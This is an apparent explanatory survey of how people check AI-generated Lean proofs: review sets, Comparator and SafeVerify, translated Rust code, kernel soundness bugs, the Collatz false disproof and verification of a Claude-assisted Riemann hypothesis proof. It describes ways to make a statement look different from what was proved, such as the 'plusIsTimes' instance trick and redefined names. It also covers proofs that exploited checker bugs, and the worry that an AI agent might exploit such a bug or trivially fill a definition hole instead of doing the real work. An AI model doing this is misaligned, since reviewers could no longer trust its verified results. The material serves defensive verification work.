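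The tool finds no axioms in the example, but it reports only those it finds in statements and definitions. It warns separately about unfinished proofs and proofs that rely on compiled code. A reader still needs Lean's own command to list every axiom behind the proof. The name "trusted computing base" can also mislead, because OathTech uses it for the review set, while Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* uses "Trusted Code Base" for the source code of the proof checkers. Both belong to the trusted base, but a person reads the review set to find out what a theorem means and relies on the checkers to know that it has a proof.

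According to OathTech, the tool is experimental, was developed mainly with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, and has not been independently audited. The inaccuracies OathTech lists are fairly harmless. The list of definitions can be longer than necessary, because the body of a definition may contain small proofs. Lean also sometimes copies automatically chosen code into a definition, and then the tool follows the code without listing its name. A bug that dropped a definition from the list would be worse, because nobody would read that definition. A team could guard against this by generating the list with a second tool and comparing the results.

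### Review sets in six projects

*Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) presents a tool that draws a project's declarations as a graph, with an arrow for each dependency. It sorts the arrows into eight kinds, by whether the arrow starts at a theorem or a definition, whether the dependency appears in the type or only in the proof or body, and whether the arrow points to a theorem or a definition. Its algorithm, Lean Compass, deletes the two kinds that come from a theorem's proof, collects everything still reachable from the chosen theorems, and then adds every axiom in the project. The published algorithm does not follow the arrows from those added axioms, so a person who has to judge an axiom should add it to the starting points.

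The viewer also shows a confidence label for each declaration, which records how sure somebody is that the declaration means what it should. People enter the labels by hand and update them as they review. Yanahama and Sannai acknowledge that this will be hard to keep up in large projects.

They tried the algorithm on 38 theorems from six projects, one of which (XMSS) they had written themselves. "Before" counts all the project declarations that a theorem depends on, including those used only in its proof.

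| Project | Theorems | Before | Review set | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrimeNumberTheoremAnd | 8 | 213–315 | 1–2 | 99% |
| Carleson (Fourier series) | 9 | 885–1,963 | 5–105 | 96% |
| Brownian Motion | 5 | 46–227 | 2–14 | 94% |
| PhysLib (theoretical physics) | 5 | 29–337 | 11–94 | 69% |
| FLT (Fermat's Last Theorem) | 6 | 4–31 | 1–16 | 60% |
| XMSS (digital signatures) | 5 | 9–45 | 8–22 | 27% |

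The percentages overstate the saving. A reviewer who trusts the kernel would never have read the lemmas inside the proofs, so the tool mainly saves the work of finding the relevant definitions and checking that none is missing. The percentages also rank the projects misleadingly. XMSS has the smallest reduction, but none of its theorems leaves more than 22 declarations to read. For one Carleson theorem, `forest_union`, the tool removes 91% of the declarations and still leaves 105. Most review sets are small for projects of this size. The median across all 38 theorems is nine declarations, and 33 of the sets have 27 or fewer.

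Yanahama and Sannai attribute the differences to the mix of declarations behind each theorem. A reader can skip nearly all of these declarations when most are lemmas, but few when most are definitions. Both cases occur within the FLT project, where one theorem goes from 31 declarations to 1, and another only from 23 to 16 because its statement depends on many specialised definitions.

The figures exclude Lean's standard library and Mathlib, which are assumed to be correct. For six of the eight theorems about prime numbers, the review set is the theorem alone, because its statement uses only names from those libraries. The guarantee also covers only the theorems that somebody chose as starting points. Readers may rely on any theorem in a library like AutoformBot's, so it has thousands of starting points, and a person must read the statement of each one.

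### Arranging the files for a reviewer

A project can also keep the material for review in a known place. In *TAIL*, a discussion on the Lean community's forum, Vergo (2025) proposed a template for AI-generated proofs that separates the main statement and its definitions from the proof, and a program that checks whether a project follows it. A strict mode forbids new definitions, so a reviewer reads one statement in Mathlib's vocabulary, while a relaxed mode allows new definitions. Vergo built most of the checks in response to what he had seen language models do when writing proofs for him.

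Jason Rute, another forum user, liked the separation. He also liked that the template, unlike Comparator (a tool that checks a proof against a reference statement), doesn't depend on a trusted outsider to supply the statement. But he thought he could trick the program into accepting a fake proof of a false statement, because it searched for banned keywords instead of examining the proofs in the form that the kernel checks. Some of the banned keywords also have legitimate uses, such as writing new tactics.

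Rute worried most about how the template treated definitions. As he understood it, all of them had to go in one place, including those that only the proof needs. For example, a proof that some continuous function is nowhere differentiable has to define such a function, perhaps at length, but a reviewer needs to check only the definitions of "continuous" and "nowhere differentiable". He saw no more reason for a reviewer to read the intermediate definitions than to read the lemmas.

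Vergo accepted most of this. He suggested dividing the definitions by whether the main statement needs them, though he expected the files to become tangled because some definitions serve both the statement and the proof. He also proposed replacing his own soundness checks with established tools. A program that follows the names makes the same division wherever the definitions are, so the layout mainly helps a reviewer find the starting point. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026) warns against judging dependencies by folder layout. It recommends separate audits of the individual theorem, everything the theorem's file imports, and the whole repository.

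### A catalogue for 162,478 lines

In a very large project, a reviewer also needs to know which theorems to start from. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) provides a catalogue for this purpose, which links each mathematical claim to the declarations and evidence behind it. An audit guide explains how to repeat the checks. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The project, which is unrelated to Lean Atlas, constructs eight infinite families of them and fifteen of the exceptional ones known as sporadic groups. Höhn specified the objects and theorems, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote the 162,478 lines of Lean.

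Höhn's audit covered 911 chosen declarations and everything they depend on, 70,266 items in all, and found only Lean's three standard axioms. He also found that the 46 main theorems depend on 88,856 lines of the project's source. That count includes the proofs, so it is only an upper limit on what a reviewer of those theorems has to read. The release doesn't give the actual amount, which could be far smaller.

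The project proves that one sporadic group, Fi₂₂, is finite, has 64,561,751,654,400 elements, is simple and is not commutative. All four statements name the group, so its entire construction is in their review set. But a reader can skip the construction if they accept the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that the project doesn't prove. Höhn explains that the classification implies that the number of elements identifies a finite simple group, with some listed exceptions that don't involve Fi₂₂. Lean has checked that the group constructed by the definition is simple and has the right number of elements, so it must be Fi₂₂. The reader would still have to read the construction to confirm that Höhn built the group in the way he describes.

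Programs allow a similar shortcut, as in the sorting example, where only `Sorts` needed a careful reading. But the theorem `Sorts insertionSort` also names the program, so the tools described here would put `insertionSort` and its helper functions in the review set. A person has to notice that `Sorts` is the specification that `insertionSort` must satisfy.

### Programs translated from Rust

The shortcut for programs works only if the function in the theorem is the one that runs. Most production software isn't written in Lean, so verification projects often translate it into Lean and prove theorems about the translation. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this with 16,700 lines of Rust, some of it experimental, for SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library. A tool called Charon extracts a simplified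 form of the code from the Rust compiler, and Aeneas turns that into Lean functions. The Lean function returns the new value of any variable that the Rust code changes in place, and a step whose arithmetic could overflow and stop the program returns either a number or a failure.

One small function replaces a number x by its remainder on division by 3,329. The Lean theorem states that if x is less than twice 3,329, the translated function doesn't fail and returns that remainder. The theorem is easy to read, but it applies to the Rust code only if Charon and Aeneas translated the code correctly, and the Lean kernel doesn't check that. Ho and colleagues therefore list both tools among the things they trust, along with the Rust compiler and two Lean tactics that rely on compiled code. They also trust axioms describing functions from Rust's standard library and special processor instructions.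 They copied the instructions' behaviour from the manufacturers' manuals, so a copying error would become an assumption of the proofs.

People on the team review the formal versions of the cryptographic standards and the theorems about the library's public functions. They don't have to trust the proofs, the loop invariants or the conditions on internal functions, so they leave most of that work to AI agents. To make review easier, the team keeps each formal standard as close as possible to the published text, ideally line by line, even when a simpler version would make the proofs easier.

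The translator can't handle some code. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, wanted to verify `fold_matrix`, a function from a toolkit for cryptographic proofs. Aeneas couldn't translate the function because it works with many number types, so they rewrote its core by hand for one type and verified the new function, `fold_step`. They describe the two as equivalent, but the theorem covers only `fold_step`, and a reviewer who cares about `fold_matrix` has to compare them. When code calls an outside library, Charon can't access the library's code, so someone may have to write axioms about how it behaves. Klaus and colleagues regard the choice of axioms as a design decision that proof search cannot settle.

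Even the specification may go through a translator. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), the specification starts as Rust code next to the program. Modified versions of Charon and Aeneas translate it into Lean, a macro converts its helper functions separately, and a custom command assembles the theorem statement. A reviewer can read the Rust and trust all these steps, or read the resulting Lean, which is harder to read. For example, the condition that x is no smaller than the smallest 32-bit integer becomes `decide (core.num.I32.MIN ≤ x) = true`.

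Translators do make mistakes, although people disagree about how serious they are. In *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) reports three classes of gap between Rust programs and the F\* versions produced by Hax, a translator from the company Cryspen. Kobeissi is a persistent critic of Cryspen and designed his example programs to exploit the gaps, and his findings don't automatically apply to Lean. His company, Symbolic Software, accepts in its summary, *The Verification Facade* (2026), that Hax does what it claims for simple functions with bounded loops and precise specifications. Klaus and colleagues kept to code of that kind. Cryspen also agrees that a proof doesn't cover everything. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, it tells users of a verified F\* library that they still have to trust the F\* framework, the compilers and any unverified code the library depends on.

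### Declarations and reading time

The size of a review set is a poor guide to how long the review will take, because declarations vary so much in length and complexity. Yanahama and Sannai use it as a stand-in for the amount of material to review, and acknowledge that they did not measure reading time. `myDvd` is a one-line declaration. Ho and colleagues' formal version of the number-theoretic transform, a step in one of the cryptographic standards, is also one declaration, but it has three nested loops that repeatedly update an array.

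The count also depends on the tools. Aeneas translates each Rust loop into two Lean definitions, as the case studies in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) show, so part of the count is due to the translator. For the same 911 declarations, Höhn's dependency audit counted 70,266 items and a separate proof checker counted 70,891.

A short review set may still be hard to check because its meaning can depend on library definitions. Yanahama and Sannai give the example of an AI system that tries to formalize 3/2 = 1.5 but omits the type of number. Lean then treats the numbers as natural numbers, for which division rounds down, and the result is the statement 3/2 = 1, which is true and has a proof. Its review set is a single line without any project definitions, but a reader who doesn't know how Lean divides natural numbers could easily mistake it for a harmless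 arithmetic slip. The one-declaration review sets in the prime number project also require the reader to know exactly what each Mathlib name means.

Ho and colleagues estimate that, with their current tools, adding another algorithm takes about a week of an agent's work and a few days of human review. Their reviewers know the cryptography, and the team wrote the specifications to be easy to review, so other projects may well need longer.

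## Is the statement on the page the one that was proved?

A review set lists the declarations a person needs to read, but their text may not mean what it appears to mean. Lean expands the text before the kernel checks it, and other parts of the project can affect the expansion. A reviewer can therefore read the right declaration, understand it as written, and still be wrong about what Lean proved.

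### How 1 + 0 can equal 0

On the Lean community's forum, Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, gave a two-line example. With different names, it looks like this:

```lean
local instance plusIsTimes : Add Nat := ⟨Nat.mul⟩
theorem looksFalse : 1 + 0 = 0 := by rfl
```

Lean looks up the meaning of `+` for each type in a record called an instance, and it normally uses the most recent one. The first line registers multiplication as the addition of natural numbers, so the theorem means that 1 times 0 is 0, which is true, and the kernel correctly accepts it. But Lean's commands for displaying the theorem still print `1 + 0 = 0`. According to Rute, the theorem also passes the build, the axiom listing and lean4checker, a tool that rechecks stored proofs with the kernel.

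The trick is easy to spot in a two-line file. In a large generated project, the instance could be in a different file from the statement, because without `local` it would apply in every file that imports this one.

Imports can also change what a name refers to. Suppose a theorem mentions `Nat.Prime`, Mathlib's definition of a prime number, inside a namespace (a named group of declarations) called `Project`. If an imported file defines `Project.Nat.Prime`, Lean uses that definition instead, even though the theorem's text hasn't changed.

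Lean also lets authors write programs that run during the build. These can generate definitions and theorem statements, as a command in the VeriContest project does, so the final statement may not appear in any source file. They are also a security risk. The Lean Language Reference warns that building a library written by a determined attacker can compromise the computer, after which no further check can be trusted. It distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, and classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This is cautious, since most of those proofs probably contain no tricks.

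A tool that computes the review set works from the expanded statement, so it should expose both the strange addition and the second `Nat.Prime`. Some independent checkers can also print a statement without the project's own notation. A reviewer still needs to know that the project's code didn't interfere with the tool or the files it reads.

After an AI system called Gauss produced a long Lean proof of a strong form of the prime number theorem, Rute (2025) asked in *Checking large AI generated projects* how to verify such work. He proposed copying the main theorem and the definitions it needs into a small template project, with the proofs left blank, for a person to inspect. Software would then check the proofs in the full project and confirm that the project had not changed anything in the template.

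### Comparator, step by step

Comparator automates this last part. The Lean FRO, the non-profit organisation that develops Lean, built it for AIMO, a series of mathematics competitions for AI systems. The person running it supplies a "challenge" file with the reference statement, such as this one about the sum of the first n odd numbers:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem sum_of_odds (n : ℕ) :
    ∑ i ∈ Finset.range n, (2 * i + 1) = n ^ 2 := sorry
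```

The solver supplies a "solution" file that contains the same theorem with a real proof, along with any lemmas and definitions the proof needs. A settings file names the theorems to compare and lists the permitted axioms, usually Lean's three standard ones:

- `propext` makes two statements equal when each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` makes related items equal after someone has grouped them into classes, in the way that 1/2 and 2/4 are the same fraction.
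- `Classical.choice` picks a member of any type that has one, without giving a rule for the choice.

A missing proof shows up as an extra axiom, and so does a calculation that relies on compiled code. A run that permits only these three axioms therefore rejects both.

Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's page in Lean's package registry, describes the steps:

1. Comparator builds the challenge file in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what the code can do. Code in the sandbox can read the computer's files, but it can write to little except the project's build folder.
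2. It exports the result as plain data, so that the later steps don't have to run any of the project's code.
3. It builds and exports the solution in the same way.
4. It looks up each named theorem in both exports and checks that every declaration used in the challenge's statement is the same in the solution. It also compares the basic declarations that have a special meaning for the kernel.
5. It checks that the solution's proofs use only the permitted axioms.
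6. It replays the solution through Lean's kernel. The user can also turn on nanoda, an independently written checker.

If all this succeeds, the solution proves the same statement as the challenge and uses no other axioms, and the kernel accepts it. Rute's example would fail at the comparison. If the challenge used ordinary addition and the solution used `plusIsTimes`, the two statements would look identical as text, but Comparator would find that they refer to different declarations.

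The guarantee assumes that the user can trust the challenge file, everything it imports and the project's build settings. It also assumes that nobody has compiled the solution on the same computer beforehand, because the solution's code could have altered the challenge. The sandbox has to work, and the user shouldn't run Comparator from an account with special privileges. The kernel has to be correct or, if nanoda is turned on, at least one of the two checkers has to be. The guarantee also depends on the operating system and the hardware.

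The assumption about imports matters most to a reviewer. If the challenge imports a file of definitions that an AI system wrote, Comparator can confirm that the solution uses those definitions, but a person still has to decide whether they are right. Downloading a ready-made copy of Mathlib raises a similar issue, since an altered copy could contain different definitions under the usual names.

### When the solver fills in a definition

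Sometimes a challenge asks for an object as well as a proof. A request for a verified sorting program could look like this, with `Sorts` as the repaired specification from the sorting example:

```lean
def mySort : List Nat → List Nat := sorry
theorem mySort_sorts : Sorts mySort := sorry
```

Comparator's documentation calls the blank program a definition hole. The solver's version can't match the blank one, so Comparator checks only that it has the right name and type, that it uses no extra axioms and that the kernel accepts it. The theorem must rule out any wrong program that passes these checks. `Sorts` is strong enough to do this, but with the order-only specification Comparator would accept the program that always returns the empty list.

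A correct theorem may still let the solver avoid the question. Reservoir gives the example of a challenge that asks the solver to fill in a blank proposition and prove that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to it. The author wants the solver to fill the blank with "true" or "false", but a solver can fill it with the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial and leaves the question open.

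Suppose a challenge is to find the number of primes below 100. The intended answer is 25, but a solver could define the answer as "the number of primes below 100" and prove the theorem in one step. The author wanted an answer in a useful form, but the theorem doesn't require one. For this reason, the documentation requires an additional verifier, possibly a human, for every solution that fills a definition hole. A program could do some of this checking, for instance by accepting only an ordinary numeral, but somebody has to decide what counts as an answer for each challenge.

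### SafeVerify

SafeVerify, written by the forum user GasStationManager, does much the same job with less protection. It takes two compiled files, one with the reference statements and one with the submission. It checks that each declaration in the reference file has a match in the submission with the same name, kind and type, and it also compares the bodies of finished definitions. It replays both files through the kernel and allows only the three standard axioms. It has been used to check some of the proofs submitted to the leaderboard of PutnamBench, a collection of competition problems.

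According to Reservoir's *SafeVerify*, the tool doesn't isolate the build, so users have to arrange their own sandbox. It also replays only the submitted file, not the files it imports. Rute relays a warning from Mario Carneiro, another Lean expert, that SafeVerify would trust even imports that the reference file doesn't have. Rute suggests running lean4checker over the whole project as well.

SafeVerify also treats any definition that depends on a blank as open to change. Suppose that the reference file contains the blank `mySort` and this definition:

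```lean
def MySortWorks : Prop := Sorts mySort
```

The definition of `MySortWorks` depends on `mySort`, so a solver could replace its body with `True`, though a reader would probably assume it is fixed. A theorem claiming `MySortWorks` would then be trivial. The documentation recommends that such a definition take the function as an input, as `Sorts` does. Comparator instead has users list each blank by name.

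### A false disproof that two checkers accepted

Comparing statements doesn't help if the kernel accepts a bad proof, as happened in July 2026 with the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly apply a rule: halve the number if it is even, and triple it and add one if it is odd. Starting from 6, the rule gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture.

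On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", produced with AI help, that had no missing steps. Both Lean and nanoda accepted it. *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*, in the Lean Language Reference, explains that the kernel had a bug that let it accept a proof of any theorem, including a contradiction. The bug worked even with Comparator. Nanoda didn't have this bug, but Kumar's proof also exploited an unrelated bug in nanoda, which somebody else had independently reported and the developers had fixed very recently. An up-to-date copy of nanoda would have had neither bug.

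Leonardo de Moura, Lean's original author, described the response in a postmortem that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* on the discussion site Tildes. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof of the Collatz conjecture to a small proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers pushed a fix an hour later. The bug was in Lean's kernel, not in the theorem's statement, so Comparator could have correctly confirmed that the theorem was the negation of the conjecture.

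Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the usual argument for running several checkers, that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. The argument is good for accidental mistakes but weaker when somebody is looking for bugs, because Kumar showed that a single proof can exploit a different bug in each checker.

Other bugs were less serious. A week before the Collatz fix, *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*, in the Lean Language Reference, reported a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. To exploit it, hostile code had to run in the same process as the kernel, so Comparator was safe. *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* then reported three more soundness issues, which the developers had fixed after finding them through adversarial testing with AI. People have also found such bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants,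 according to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post about the Collatz episode.

Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says that AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, and that some people feared an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner, who works on Lean and reviewed the Collatz fix, calls this fear theoretical. He hasn't seen an agent try it without being told to, although he has seen publicity stunts that made it look as if one had. Lean's users still need protection from people who tell agents to do this, and the same protection would work against an agent that acted on its own.

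One response was to encourage more checkers. The Lean Kernel Arena compares 36 of them on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones, and penalises accepting an invalid proof most heavily. The current official kernel handles all 247 correctly, but some of the others have accepted invalid proofs, so the value of approval from many checkers depends on how reliable those checkers are.

Breitner considered verified checkers the real solution and wrote one, con-leche. It comes with a formal proof, based on standard set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof. In the arena, it rejected 94 of the invalid proofs and declined to judge the other three. Con-leche still depends on the compiler and computer working correctly, but a mistake in its checking rules is much less likely than in an ordinary program.

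### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

These tools soon had a much larger proof to check. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and its model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (Head Topics, 2026) reports that the Lean code has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Alpöge steered the research for about six weeks but acknowledged that the proof used methods outside his field that he did not fully understand.

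He published no conventional version of the proof. In a four-page note, he explained that it would have been unreadable and mentioned reaching more than 250,000 pages (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?*, 2026). Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported this figure as fact, but according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), it was a joke he later apologised for. Either way, people could read the statement but could not check the result by reading the argument.

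### The part that people could read

The hypothesis is about the Riemann zeta function ζ. For a complex number s with a real part greater than 1, ζ(s) is the sum of 1/nˢ over all positive whole numbers n. There is exactly one way to extend this smoothly to every complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and mathematicians call these the trivial zeros. The Riemann hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2. Mathlib puts it like this:

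```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

Each underscore introduces an assumption without giving it a name.

| Clause | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | For every complex number s, |
| `(_ : riemannZeta s = 0)` | if ζ(s) is zero, |
| `(_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1))` | and s is not −2, −4, −6 and so on, |
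| `(_ : s ≠ 1)` | and s is not 1, |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then the real part of s is one half |

If the definition covered only real numbers instead of the type `ℂ`, the statement would be an easy theorem that mathematicians have long known, because the only real zeros are the trivial ones. Without the clause about −2, −4 and −6, the statement would be false, since −2 is a zero and its real part isn't one half. The formula has n + 1 in it because natural numbers in Lean start at 0.

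The condition that s isn't 1 doesn't weaken the theorem. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must return something for every input, and Mathlib's version returns about −0.98 there. Since this isn't zero, the condition excludes no zeros, and with it the reader doesn't need to know about the arbitrary value.

The division in the last clause is safe, unlike the one in the earlier example, where 3/2 came out as 1. The real part of s is a real number, so Lean treats `1 / 2` as a real number too, and the result is one half instead of zero.

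The remaining definition to check is `riemannZeta`. Mathlib defines it through a more general function rather than by the familiar sum, so unfolding the definition takes a reader through several layers of analysis. A shorter check uses Mathlib's theorems that `riemannZeta` equals the sum when the real part of s is greater than 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties away from 1, so the definition must be right however Mathlib constructs it. The same kind of shortcut worked for the group Fi₂₂.

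*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that developed this theory and stated the hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll also proved Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, which gives further reason to think the definitions behave as they should. Their paper appeared about 20 months before Alpöge's announcement, so nobody had adjusted the statement to suit his proof. Few verification projects start with a reference statement that experts have already examined for other reasons.

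### Checking 17 million lines in a day

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published his checks on the day of the announcement. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports results for five main theorems, including the hypothesis itself and more general versions of it.

| Check | Result | Problem it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Compile every file | 175,187 files, no errors | Broken or missing steps |
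| List the axioms behind the five theorems | Only the three standard ones | Unproved assumptions |
| Compare the libraries with the official copies | 8,322 Mathlib files and 378 others identical | Altered definitions |
| Replay every file through Lean's kernel | All accepted | Declarations that bypassed the kernel |
| Run nanoda and con-leche on the exported proof | Both accepted it | A bug in one checker |
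| Run lean4lean, another checker, on every file | All accepted | A bug in one checker |
| Compare the theorems with the reference statements | All five matched | A proof of something else |

Comparing the library files is easy to overlook, but the meaning of the statement depends on them. If somebody had distributed an altered copy of Mathlib with the proof, `RiemannHypothesis` could have had its usual name and a different meaning. Sutherland also found that his export of the reference statements was identical to one another person had published.

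The independent checkers were quick. According to Head Topics, nanoda took just under 28 minutes and con-leche about three and a quarter minutes. Five files initially exceeded a computation limit in lean4lean but passed after Sutherland raised the limit.

Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, an agent built on the same family of models that had helped write the proof. The results came from ordinary programs that anybody could run, and many people did, so this overlap is less worrying than it would be if he had asked the agent for its opinion of the proof.

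On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof were correct. This joint statement gives four reasons:

- Experts in Lean and number theory had examined Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
- Two tools, Comparator and con-leche's comparison mode, had confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's library was exactly Mathlib's statement. For this purpose, the community had put the statement in a separate file that imported only Mathlib.
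- Several checkers had accepted the exported proof, including Lean's official kernel, con-leche and con-ron, another verified checker.

The separate file meets Comparator's requirement for a trustworthy reference statement. Because the checkers worked on exported data, any hostile code in the 17 million lines could not have interfered with them.

Some checks were still running when the joint statement appeared. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that on 22 November Sutherland's page still listed two further checks with the official kernel as running, although the same kernel had already accepted each file separately. The joint statement presumably relied on someone else's completed run. By then, a rebuild on a computer with no network connection had also reproduced the 61.5-billion-byte exported proof exactly.

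This is much stronger evidence than there was for the Collatz disproof. A false proof would have had to exploit bugs in the repaired official kernel, in nanoda and in lean4lean, and also get past a checker formally proved to accept nothing false. It is hard to see how that could happen by accident, and it would be extremely difficult to do deliberately.

### Equivalent statements and generalisations

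Head Topics reports that Sutherland also tested whether the proof could be used to derive other statements equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. A well-known equivalent is that, for large x, the error in a standard estimate of the number of primes below x never exceeds some constant times √x · log x. There are about 37.6 billion primes below one trillion, and Freedom Bunker gives the error there as only 38,262.

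A derivation of this kind helps reviewers because the new statement doesn't mention the zeta function. Somebody who knows about primes and integrals could accept the result without trusting `riemannZeta`. They would have to check the new statement's definitions instead, but these might be more familiar. A wrong definition of zeta would also be unlikely to lead to a correct and very precise fact about primes.

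The joint statement certifies only the classical Riemann hypothesis. The more general theorems concern Dirichlet L-functions (a family of functions related to zeta), and Sutherland's comparison shows that Alpöge's versions match the reference file. But the expert examination described in the joint statement was of `RiemannHypothesis`, so anyone who wants to rely on the other theorems should read them too. Their name doesn't establish what they cover, because some mathematicians use "generalized Riemann hypothesis" for Dirichlet L-functions and others use it for a much wider class. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) makes clear that the verified theorems don't cover that wider class.

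Mathematicians have so far had little chance to learn from the proof. ENTER.CO quotes Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who thinks it "exceedingly likely to be correct" but says no human understands it yet. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has published a draft explanation of its methods for other mathematicians. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, had not decided whether to award the prize when International Business Times reported on the case in December. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the prize rules came from "a pre-AI era".

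## What do side-by-side displays show a reviewer?

Comparator can confirm that a project proves exactly the statement in a reference file. Most generated projects have no such file, so the reviewer has to compare the Lean code with a textbook, a paper or a written requirement. Several tools put the two texts side by side, which saves a lot of searching, but the reviewer still has to compare them.

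### Blueprints

A Lean blueprint is a document that describes each definition and theorem in ordinary mathematical English and links it to the Lean declaration that formalizes it. Patrick Massot's program leanblueprint turns the document into a web page and draws a graph of how the items depend on one another. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) describes a well-known early use, in which Terence Tao and others formalized a proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture. Volunteers could work on a single lemma without understanding the whole proof.

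A reviewer can open a node, read the English and follow the link to the Lean code. Colours show progress. As Massot (2024) explained on the Lean forum, a node turns darker once it and everything it depends on are fully formalized, and an orange border marks a node that isn't ready for formalization. In leanblueprint, authors enter the links, dependencies and progress marks by hand. The `checkdecls` command confirms that each linked Lean declaration exists, but it doesn't check the dependencies or compare the English with the code.

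The graph also shows only the items somebody chose to include, whereas the Lean Atlas viewer draws all of a project's declarations. A definition can therefore be in a theorem's review set but missing from the blueprint.

### English inside the Lean file

Hand-entered links and progress marks become outdated as the code changes. Zhu, Monticone and colleagues (2026), in *LeanArchitect*, present a tool that stores the English in the Lean file, as an annotation on the declaration it describes. With an annotation, the faulty `IsPrime` from the table of errors could look like this:

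```lean
@[blueprint "def:is-prime"
  (statement := /-- A number is prime if it is at least 2 and
  has no divisors except 1 and itself. -/)]
def IsPrime (p : Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ d, d ∣ p → d = 1 ∨ d = p
```

LeanArchitect copies the English into the blueprint and works out most of the rest from the code. It finds dependencies by following the names the declaration uses, and it marks an item as complete if there is no `sorry`. Authors can add dependencies or exclude ones the tool found.

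The English description here requires a prime to be at least 2, but the code doesn't. LeanArchitect would publish the two together and mark the definition as complete, because it doesn't compare their meanings. It keeps each description attached to the right declaration, with the right status, but the reader has to notice when the description and the code disagree.

Zhu and colleagues tested a conversion script on the blueprints of five large projects and found mistakes in the hand-made versions. The Carleson blueprint included a theorem that the project didn't use. The Brownian Motion blueprint marked a lemma as unused although something depended on it. Other blueprints failed to label theorems that were already in Mathlib, or recorded progress for statements but not for proofs. All of the reported mistakes concern links and labels, which a program can compute. The conversions therefore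 provide little evidence of how often the English and the Lean code disagree.

Tao found one wrong statement through the graph after the project PrimeNumberTheoremAnd switched to LeanArchitect in January 2026. Side-by-Side Blueprint's *dress-blueprint-action*, the documentation of a related tool, quotes his account. He noticed that the final theorems on a problem of Erdős had no connection to the surrounding lemmas, and that their AI-written proofs were "suspiciously short". The problem needed an upper limit on the number of factors in a product ("at most"), but Tao had asked for a lower limit ("at least"), which was trivial to prove.

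The graph helped because the wrong statement was so easy that its proof needed none of the lemmas. The proof of a theorem with a slightly wrong constant would probably still use them, and the graph would look normal. Tao also says the mistake was in his own request, so displaying that request next to the Lean statement might have shown two texts that agreed.

The case study by Zhu and colleagues shows how a graph can direct attention to the right place. They asked GPT-5 Pro to plan a proof of Taylor's theorem for functions of several variables and to write the lemmas in Lean with their proofs left blank. The automated prover Aristotle then tried to fill in the proofs, and the graph showed which lemmas remained unproved. After some revision, only three remained. The researchers found that these lemmas used Lean's ordinary derivative, `deriv`, for a function that was only known to be differentiable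 on an interval. They switched to `derivWithin`, which ignores points outside the interval, and finished the proofs by hand. The failed proofs exposed the lemmas because the lemmas were false as stated. The graph would have used green for a lemma that was merely too weak.

### Two panels

Eric Vergo, who proposed the TAIL template, built Side-by-Side Blueprint on top of LeanArchitect. Its pages show the English next to the Lean code. A reader can point at a Lean name to see its type and documentation, or at a variable to highlight its other uses. The English and Lean proofs open together, and a reviewer who only wants the statements can leave both closed. In the graph, dashed arrows show what a statement depends on and solid arrows show what a proof depends on, so a reviewer can find roughly the review set by following the dashed arrows. The tool also warns about disconnected parts of the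 graph, like Tao's theorems.

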